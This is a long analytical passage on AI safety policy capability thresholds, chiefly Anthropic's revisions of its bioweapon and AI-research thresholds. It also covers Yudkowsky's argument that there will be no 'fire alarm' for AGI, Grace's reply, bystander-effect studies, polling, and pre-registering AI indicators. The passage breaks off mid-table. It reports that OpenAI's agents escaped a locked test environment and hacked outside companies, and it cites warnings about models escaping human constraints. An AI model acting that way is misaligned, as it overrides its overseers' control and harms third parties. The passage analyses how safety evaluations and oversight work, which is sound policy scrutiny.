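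In November 2026, for example, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the system cards (long safety documents) that Anthropic publishes with its models, quotes the results of an exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for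 feasibility, and the model overestimated how novel its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it, such as 30 working days or a feasibility score of 6. Without an answer, staff can interpret the measurements as supporting either decision.

In September, Anthropic had judged Opus 5.5 largely by comparison with an earlier model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, it differed "only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. This reasoning depends on the earlier judgement being secure, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had described that judgement as held "with some uncertainty". Repeated comparisons of this kind could also let a company pass a threshold without identifying the model that crossed it, if each model is only modestly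 better than the last.

### What changed, and when

Anthropic keeps a public changelog of its safety policy, so outsiders can compare each revision with the models that existed at the time. The table lists changes to the thresholds and to the consequences of reaching them.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided now triggers more testing instead of stronger safeguards | At the levels first considered, the ability didn't call for ASL-3 | Before Anthropic had reported any model reaching it |
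| October 2024 | A general case that a model is far from a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests "may miss emerging risks" or be too cautious | Before any model needed ASL-3 |
| March 2025 | The AI research threshold becomes two, and help to state weapons programmes gets its own threshold | To clarify what requires more than ASL-3 | Before any model needed ASL-3 |
| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The threats in question don't depend much on theft by insiders | Eight days before the first ASL-3 model |
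| 26 May 2026 | CB-2 now requires that a model can replace scarce experts | "To better track the threat model of concern" | Two weeks before Claude Mythos 5 |
| 8 July 2026 | Faster AI research doesn't count if overall progress stays steady | Steady progress may continue without speeding up | After Anthropic had said the threshold was getting hard to rule out |

The first three changes came before the result, as the checklist requires, and the March 2025 revision added a danger to watch for. The later changes came when models were close to the thresholds.

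The rewording of the CB-2 threshold is the most disputed. The earlier version covered models that could significantly help threat actors, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes its focus as help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* calls the new version strictly harder to cross, because it treats a shortage of top specialists as the only obstacle that matters. A model that made an existing expert team much faster might no longer cross it. Mowshowitz also points out that the policy called the change a revision, while the system card published two days later called it a clarification.

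Anthropic then judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is very close to the threshold wording Anthropic had dropped two weeks before. It doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, because the sentence doesn't specify what the uplift would be for. But evaluations like these take time, so Anthropic probably had at least early results when it changed the wording. It could have removed much of the suspicion by judging Mythos 5 under both wordings, just as ARC Prize published scores with two harnesses.

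OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also revised their lists of dangers. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated models on persuasion, among other risks, and barred the release of any model that scored above "medium" after safeguards. OpenAI had rated several of its models medium for persuasion by April 2025, when it removed the category from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. OpenAI's revision also let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

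### "Substantially" and "double"

In 2025, Anthropic described ASL-3 as appropriate for AI that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with basic scientific training to make or obtain such weapons. In a press report preserved by Longterm Wiki, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said Anthropic's modelling suggested that a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID with Claude Opus 4.

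Nobody has said how large an increase must be to count as substantial, or how to measure one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice's chance of success rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. This is a tenfold increase, but a rise of only 0.9 percentage points. If 50 novices try each year, the expected number of successes rises from one every 20 years to one every two years. If one novice tries each decade, it rises from one every 10,000 years to one every 1,000 years. Two careful evaluators could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

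The threshold for automating AI research is numerical, but people dispute the number too. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to help double the rate of progress. Anthropic explained in April 2026 that the previous version could be read as either twice as much progress in AI or twice as much output per researcher, and that it had intended the first. The July revision settled another ambiguity. If progress would have slowed to half of last year's pace without AI tools but continues at the same pace with them, AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. This doesn't count under the July wording.

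Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself, and a steady pace isn't a sign of that. The overall pace is also easier to observe than what the pace would be without AI tools. But the revision ruled out the kind of evidence that soon appeared. According to Mowshowitz, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Mowshowitz strongly objects to Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. If METR's factor compares Anthropic's actual pace with its pace without AI, even a confirmed factor of 3 wouldn't settle whether the model had crossed it under the July wording.

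Outside testing doesn't currently settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR (2026) examined how Opus 5.5 might affect AI research, using five tasks and ten business days of access. In its system card, Anthropic describes the external findings as consistent with its own conclusion. METR wrote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Both statements can be true, but a reader who sees only Anthropic's may think that someone outside the company has checked the model against the threshold.

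### When every model passes the test

Tests for dangerous abilities can become saturated, as the ARC-AGI puzzles did. Easy tests are useful for ruling out danger. If a model can't answer textbook questions about viruses, it presumably can't replace a leading virologist. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because many harmless models could get one.

Suppose that 99 percent of models above a danger threshold would score high on such a test, and so would 90 percent of capable models below it (both figures are invented). A low score would be very reassuring, because it cuts the odds of danger to a tenth of what they were, while a high score raises them by only 10 percent. Once every new model scores high, evaluators learn almost nothing from the test and must find a harder one or rely on judgement.

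This has happened at Anthropic. *Section 2*, a digest of the system card for its April 2026 model Mythos Preview, reports that the model saturated many of the concrete tests, so the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgement calls. In February Anthropic had already admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for each later model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Harder tests exist, but they take a lot of human work. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on such exercises. The newest automated test for CB-2 that its authors knew of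 dated from May.

In a manipulation test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. Both are real flaws. If simulated people are easier to fool than real ones, a low score would be reassuring but a high score would be ambiguous. In that case, the test can never show that a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic should have said so before running it.

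### Who has to prove what

A company can add safeguards when tests show that a model is dangerous, or it can add them unless tests show that the model is safe. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor. A company that runs weak tests can avoid adding safeguards under the first rule, but under the second it has to add them if the tests don't show that the model is safe.

In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a version of the second rule, requiring itself to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from the thresholds. Its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release under the ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The rule took effect with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to *System card*, a summary of that model's weapons evaluations, Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out that the model gave the kind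 of help ASL-3 was meant to address.

Adding safeguards when a company can't rule out that a model is dangerous is a sound policy. Safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous, multiplied by the harm they would prevent, exceeds their cost. If the harm would be 50 times the cost, they break even at a 2 percent chance. But this rule makes the threshold a worse indicator of danger, because a company that can't rule something out may still think it unlikely. Someone who cites the move to ASL-3 as proof that Claude Opus 4 could help build a bioweapon is claiming more than Anthropic had found.

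By 2026 the burden of proof had partly moved back. Anthropic classified Mythos 5 as below the CB-2 threshold on a "much less clear judgment", which would hardly have shown that the model was sufficiently far from it. The company nevertheless gave Fable 5 expanded biology safeguards. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* concludes from this case that companies make many of their real decisions before a model has clearly crossed a threshold.

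Users are safer with early safeguards than with a strict label and no safeguards. But because Anthropic already applies wider biology protections, crossing the CB-2 threshold would change less than the policy suggests. The safeguards can also change while the threshold stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent because they were stopping too many harmless requests, though it still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

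### Learning or retreat

Anthropic's best defence is that its first thresholds were guesses. It says it chose its original self-copying threshold as "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. If the guess was wrong, keeping to it would have taken up safety staff's time without protecting anyone. Anthropic also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because it found that the shorter interval left teams too little time to improve the evaluations.

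Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 rewrite separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It therefore dropped the promise before it had been tested, expecting that keeping it would become difficult.

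GovAI's analysts think it is better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. They welcome the new risk reports but note that these still rely largely on the company's own account. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Even if early thresholds were guesses, critics can ask why the corrections make them harder to meet, since some bad guesses should turn out too lax. Anthropic did add new thresholds in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 it chose the harder-to-meet reading of its AI research threshold, and Mowshowitz thinks the same is true of CB-2. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he supported the model's February release but wrote that "the process Anthropic uses is breaking down".

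More basically, Mowshowitz doubts whether the tests could give a warning in time. Mythos 5.2 was only modestly better than its predecessors, and its poor judgement still limited it. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around such failures and a model's usefulness will jump, but is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." The ARC-AGI results show how such a jump could happen. Two changes to the software around GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score without any change to the model. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, though it thought the risk of serious underestimation was low.

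Anthropic's original policy guarded against jumps by requiring a sixfold buffer in computing power between the models the company had tested and the danger level, so that a warning would come early. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. That was an honest reason, but this uncertainty makes a safety margin more necessary. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a partial substitute that keeps CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adds a warning level between them for each obstacle to making a weapon that AI removes. A company would still have to decide in advance what counts as removing an obstacle.

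## The argument that no event will make everyone agree that AGI is near

A capability threshold defines when one company should act. Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that no event will do this for everyone by making it obvious that AGI is near, although many people expect one. He described this as the lack of a "fire alarm" for AGI.

### The argument

Yudkowsky's case has five steps:

1. People who see an ambiguous sign of danger often do nothing because they are afraid of looking foolish. They tend to mistake this fear for doubt about whether the danger is real.
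2. A fire alarm gets people out of a building by making it socially safe to leave. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms turn out to be false.
3. Major inventions often look distant until shortly before they happen, even to the people who make them.
4. People can dispute any sign of AGI short of AGI itself, so no sign will work like a fire alarm.
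5. Anyone who waits for an alarm before working on AI safety will therefore start too late, and should start now.

Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky uses these examples to argue that an invention can surprise even the people who build it. He adds that outsiders know even less, because the date depends on what the leading team knows.

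He chose these cases because the inventors were surprised, so the cases can't show how common such surprises are. Herbert Simon made the opposite mistake, predicting a computer chess champion thirty years too early. But the argument depends only on the claim that an expert's sense that something is decades away can be poor evidence, and the examples do show that.

The claim that people can dispute any sign is stronger. When a machine does something impressive, an observer can conclude that AI has advanced or that the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky mostly concluded from Deep Blue that chess was easier than it looked and from AlphaGo that AI had advanced, but he accepted that others could argue the reverse. He also listed what prominent researchers had said would persuade them that AGI was close. They would have to see how to build it with their current tools, stop finding their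 own work difficult, or be very impressed by a machine's intelligence. He thought these things would happen only when AGI had arrived or nearly arrived.

At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they named a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas. The prediction about Winograd schemas seems to have held, but a program scored 90 percent in November 2019, only about a year after the two years were up. It was a good question because the answers could be checked in two years, rather than the decades it would take to check "AGI is far away".

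### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms relies on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Participants filled out questionnaires in a room while smoke poured in through a vent. They were either alone, in groups of three, or with two people who worked for the researchers and ignored the smoke. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016) gives the rate at which participants reported the smoke in each condition.

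| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
| --- | --- |
| One participant | 75% |
| Three participants | 38% |
| One participant and two passive confederates | 10% |

According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, the 38 percent is the share of groups in which anyone reported the smoke (three of eight). This makes the effect larger than it looks. If three people each had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke and acted independently, at least one would report it 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.25³).

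The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately have doubts but misread one another's outward calm as a sign that nobody else does. In Yudkowsky's version, people suspect a fire but are embarrassed to show fear. Katja Grace (2021), who surveys AI researchers, replied that Latané and Darley preferred another version, in which the others' calm convinces people that the smoke is harmless. People misled in this way need better information rather than the permission to act that embarrassed people need. The three rates fit both versions. Some of the delay occurred because groups were slower to notice the smoke. The first person in a group took over 20 seconds to notice it, compared with about 5 seconds for someone alone.

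Later studies support the general finding, though most are about helping a stranger, not escaping danger. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O'Mahony) describes a 1981 review in which people helped more often when alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect.

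The bystander effect was weaker when the danger was obvious. In an experiment reported by The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50 percent of people who were alone went to help, but only 6 percent of those with another person did. When he was large and brutal, 44 percent of those alone and 40 percent of those with another person helped. Skeptoid cites a study of videos of real street conflicts, in which somebody intervened about 90 percent of the time, and more often when more people were around. So people in groups hesitate mainly when they can't tell whether there is an emergency. This supports Yudkowsky's argument if the signs of AGI stay ambiguous, but not if AI causes an obvious disaster first.

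Kinateder and Warren also ran the experiment that bears most directly on fire alarms. They told 150 people they were in a study of visual attention. Ten minutes into the task, a fire alarm went off. Some participants were alone, and others were with a confederate who either ignored the alarm or walked out. Half the participants were in a real room and half in a virtual copy of it. The table shows how many participants left.

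| The other person | Real room | Virtual room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody else present | 17 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Ignored the alarm | 3 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Walked out | 23 of 25 | 15 of 25 |

In the real room, only a fifth of the participants thought the alarm was part of the experiment. Yet just 12 percent left when they were beside someone who ignored it, about the same as the 10 percent who reported smoke beside two passive confederates in 1968. An alarm that everybody could hear did not make people feel free to leave. They were much more likely to leave when they saw another person do so. Participants in a laboratory may be unusually reluctant to abandon a task, but the same applies to the experiment Yudkowsky relies on.

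### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that people are ashamed to show fear and that this makes societies too slow to respond to danger. But she doubts that anyone is waiting for an alarm. She thinks real fire alarms work for more ordinary reasons. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, and give a cautious person something other than a hunch to point to. In a university dormitory, students also leave because someone in authority will be angry if they stay inside.

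In Grace's experience, when people smell smoke, one of them asks whether the others smell it too, another agrees, and somebody gets up to look. She thinks societies often respond to risks in the same way. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and investigated. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence of depletion, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also began with a small group and grew despite opposition from other scientists. The bombing of Hiroshima may be the closest thing to a global alarm, but Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

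A reader commenting on *Beyond fire alarms*, a copy of Grace's post, objects that this doesn't refute Yudkowsky. Even if alarms are rare for every kind of risk, their absence may still be very bad, because without one people can't quickly learn that others share their worry. Grace partly concedes this, writing that the usual process of accumulating evidence and argument doesn't look obviously adequate for AI. Her examples show that people can respond without an alarm, but not that they will respond in time.

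Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone must do when it sounds. Writing such a rule long before any fire doesn't make its author look frightened, and those who later follow it are only obeying the rule. Yudkowsky argues that events won't supply an unmistakable sign, which doesn't rule out governments or companies agreeing on an arbitrary one. The capability thresholds in safety policies attempt this, though their vague wording and late revisions show how hard it is for an organization to write a threshold it can't later override.

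### Whether the claim can fail

Yudkowsky's central prediction is that until an AGI is running, there will be no unmistakable sign that everyone knows about and agrees on. This is falsifiable, because a single such sign would refute it, but defenders could reject an apparent counterexample in three ways. They could point to one dissenter as proof that not "everyone" agrees. Because AGI has no fixed definition, they could also say that AGI already existed by the time agreement formed. Finally, if there were a general panic, which would look most like a counterexample, they could cite Yudkowsky's claim that any such panic would be a coincidence, based on terrible reasoning and unrelated to how close AGI was.

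A measurable version would have to say how many people must agree and when. For example, a "consensus alarm" could count as having gone off if surveys within 90 days of a named public event met these conditions (the numbers are arbitrary, but somebody has to choose some):

- At least 80 percent of AI researchers, and of the public in both the United States and China, say that AGI will probably arrive within five years, using one written definition.
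- At least 80 percent of each group expect most other people to say the same.
- In the last survey before the event, fewer than half of each group thought AGI would probably arrive within five years.
- A panel named beforehand finds that no existing system met the definition when the event happened.

The question about other people matters because a fire alarm is supposed to let people know what others know. If 80 percent of people expected AGI soon but only 30 percent thought that most others did, they would be like the people in the smoky room. The requirement that fewer than half expected AGI soon beforehand distinguishes an alarm from the gradual change that Grace expects. The definition doesn't depend on people's reasons, so nobody could discount a panic for being badly reasoned.

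### Individuals and elites since 2023

Individuals can change their minds without an event that convinces everyone. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Patel named the evidence and gave new dates, so others can check the revision.

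The same evidence did not persuade everyone. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, Ege Erdil of Mechanize gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, we should expect such disagreement even after a very impressive result.

Leading figures in AI have become much more willing to express alarm. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yudkowsky's essay had imagined heads of major AI research groups still mocking such fears when AGI was one step away. He said he had invented parts of this picture to make it concrete, but several of the most important research heads have instead voiced these fears.

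Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a series of events that raised alarm again in 2026. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. This prompted the Trump administration to start acting as a gatekeeper for the industry, though nobody had established that AGI was near. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

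A week later, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case slowing it ever becomes necessary. OpenAI supported the letter, saying that the world may need to control the pace "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

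The signatories therefore agreed that the world should have a brake, but not that it was time to use it. In Grace's terms, they wanted help building an alarm. The letter may also have worked like the person who walks out of the room, since each employee who read it could see that over a thousand others were worried enough to sign. But because employees chose whether to sign, the letter doesn't show what most employees of these companies think.

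In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, although he still opposes a general pause. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who lead rival companies, publicly backed the call, even though a slowdown might cost them all money. When Amodei set out a detailed plan in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, still called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies being regulated. Warnings from AI companies are easy to dispute this way because their leaders know the most about the technology and also have the most to gain from the rules.

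Trump's position has changed, though not steadily. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early October he announced a task force on AI, and in November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Accepting guardrails is a real change from calling the danger a hoax, but it doesn't mean he agrees that AGI is near.

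Also in November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay shows that people in China can now publish such worries in an official journal, though the leadership may not share them.

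### Researchers and the public

Researchers are far from a consensus on when AGI will arrive. The median forecast was 2050 in the LEAP panel and 2047 in the survey cited by Sarma and colleagues. Both forecasts predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and a new survey might give earlier dates. But for 80 percent of either group to expect AGI within five years, at least 30 percent of its respondents would have to move their dates from 2047 or later to about 2031.

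Polls of the public are mostly about danger, not about when AGI will arrive, and the answers depend heavily on the question. The table compares Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and a poll for The Argument described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

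| Poll of Americans in 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac, September | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune, September | There is a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | about two-thirds |
| The Argument, May to June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| The Argument, May to June | AI is one of their two most important issues | 6% |

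Somebody could cite the first row to show that the public is alarmed and the last row to show that it isn't. A poll by The Argument found that a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. These voters resemble the people sitting in the smoke, although a voter can take AI seriously and still rank two other issues higher. The poll also predates the July disclosures. The scenario AI 2027 wrongly forecast how much the public would care about AI.

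In the longest series of comparable survey answers, concern about AI jumped once and then leveled off. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the extinction statement in May 2023, so either could have contributed. The share was still 52 percent in June 2026, despite three years of rapid progress. But Pew asked about daily life, and fear of human extinction may have changed differently. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March of that year.

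The public has also become more divided. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Liberals and conservatives lived through the same events, but only liberals became more worried, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that people will keep disagreeing about what the signs mean.

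However, Americans agree much more about what to do. Quinnipiac found that 91 percent thought it was important to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. People can support the same rules for different reasons. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

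So no event has yet made everyone agree that AGI is near, and Yudkowsky's central prediction has held so far. This is only weak evidence for his view over Grace's, because Grace doesn't think societies usually respond to a single alarm either, and the lack of one is about equally likely under both views. They disagree about what happens without an alarm: Yudkowsky expected people to stay about as uncertain until very near the end, while Grace expected concern and action to grow gradually. The rise in elite alarm since 2023 and the broad support for safety rules fit Grace's account better.

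Yudkowsky could reply that the end is near, since the essay allows for blatant signs shortly before AGI arrives. Whether that reply holds depends on when AGI arrives. If there is still no AGI in 2035, the warning about extinction that the heads of the leading laboratories signed in 2023 will have come at least twelve years before it, which is hard to describe as very near the end. If AGI arrives in 2027, the warning will have come about four years before it, and Grace's gradual process may have been too slow.

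## Writing down in advance what an indicator predicts

Neither Yudkowsky nor Grace had said how much concern about AI, by what date, would count against their view, so each could interpret events since 2023 as consistent with their own view. Medical researchers running a drug trial once had similar freedom. They could measure many outcomes, see which had improved, and present one of those as the outcome they had set out to study. Pre-registration takes that choice away because the researchers publish what they will measure and how they will judge the result before they have any data. Pre-registering an AI indicator means publishing what it predicts and how to judge the prediction before anyone knows the outcome.

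Choosing which result to report after seeing them all can mislead people even when no one is dishonest. A useless treatment has about a 5 percent chance of producing a "statistically significant" difference on any one outcome. If a team measures ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one such difference is 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Someone who watches ten AI indicators and reports only the one that came out positive has also had ten chances to get a positive result by luck.

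### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published later. All of the later teams, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their outcomes in a public database before publishing.

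Because the split is so clean, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials had compared new drugs with tougher alternatives, and found that about the same share used a placebo (60 percent before, 64 percent after). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. They say their design doesn't show that registration caused the change.

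The 25 later trials provide better evidence. Twelve of them found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of these trials might have reported success.

The 8 percent seems low even for big trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large medical trials, and 33 of them (28 percent) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

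Some psychology journals offer registered reports, where reviewers assess a study's plan and the journal decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

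But researchers chose the format themselves, and they may prefer registered reports for ideas they already doubt. The format also changes two things at once, since it fixes the hypothesis in advance and guarantees that a negative result will be published. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) wrote that there was still relatively little evidence that the format worked as intended, and set out to match registered reports with similar ordinary papers.

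Both comparisons count positive results, so neither directly shows that the registered findings were more often true. They do show that positive results can be far more common in ordinary literatures than in studies where researchers commit to their plans in advance.

### A worked registration

One candidate for registration is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a large set, mostly in software, then fits a curve that predicts a model's success rate from that time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can run by itself.

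The required reliability makes a large difference. METR (2026) gives the formula for any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 0.6, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours.

A prediction written down in advance has to name the source that will be used to judge it, because reported figures for the same model can differ. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Huxiu's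 essay gave a figure for Astra of only about 12 hours at 50 percent reliability.

The registration below tests the hypothesis that a leading company's AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. It uses Cotra's definition of full automation, under which dismissing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25 percent. The choices and probabilities are invented.

| Part | Entry |
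| --- | --- |
| Observable and source | A public model's 50 percent time horizon divided by GPT-6 Astra's, using the figures METR plots for both from the same tasks and analysis. If METR plots two figures for a model, the lower counts. |
| Threshold | 10 or more |
| Date | The model comes out by 31 December 2027, and the judge reads METR's figures on 31 March 2028. |
| What will not count | Runs where the model broke the task's rules, companies' own figures, conversions from other benchmarks, and unreleased models |
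| Judge | A named person outside METR and the AI companies, with a named deputy |
| Public timestamp | A post on a forecasting site by 31 December 2026, with an archived copy |
| Amendments | Allowed until any model reaches a ratio of 5. The old wording stays public, and the judge reports the result under both. |

The threshold of ten is based on two possible rates of progress over the roughly 16 months between Astra's launch and the end of 2027. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the best model at the end of that period will have a horizon about 22 times Astra's. If doubling slows to once every seven months, the rate METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, the horizon will be about 5 times Astra's. Ten is roughly the geometric mean of 5 and 22.

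Registering a ratio between two models' time horizons is safer than registering a number of hours, because an error that inflates both horizons by the same proportion cancels out of the ratio. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent.

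Equal ratios don't necessarily mean equal progress, though. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A tenfold increase from a work week could be harder or easier than earlier ones, and anyone registering a prediction should allow for this when choosing the probabilities.

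The registration must also include those probabilities and the conclusions that follow from them. Suppose its author initially gives full automation by the end of 2028 a 30 percent chance.

| Result | Chance if research is automated by then | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
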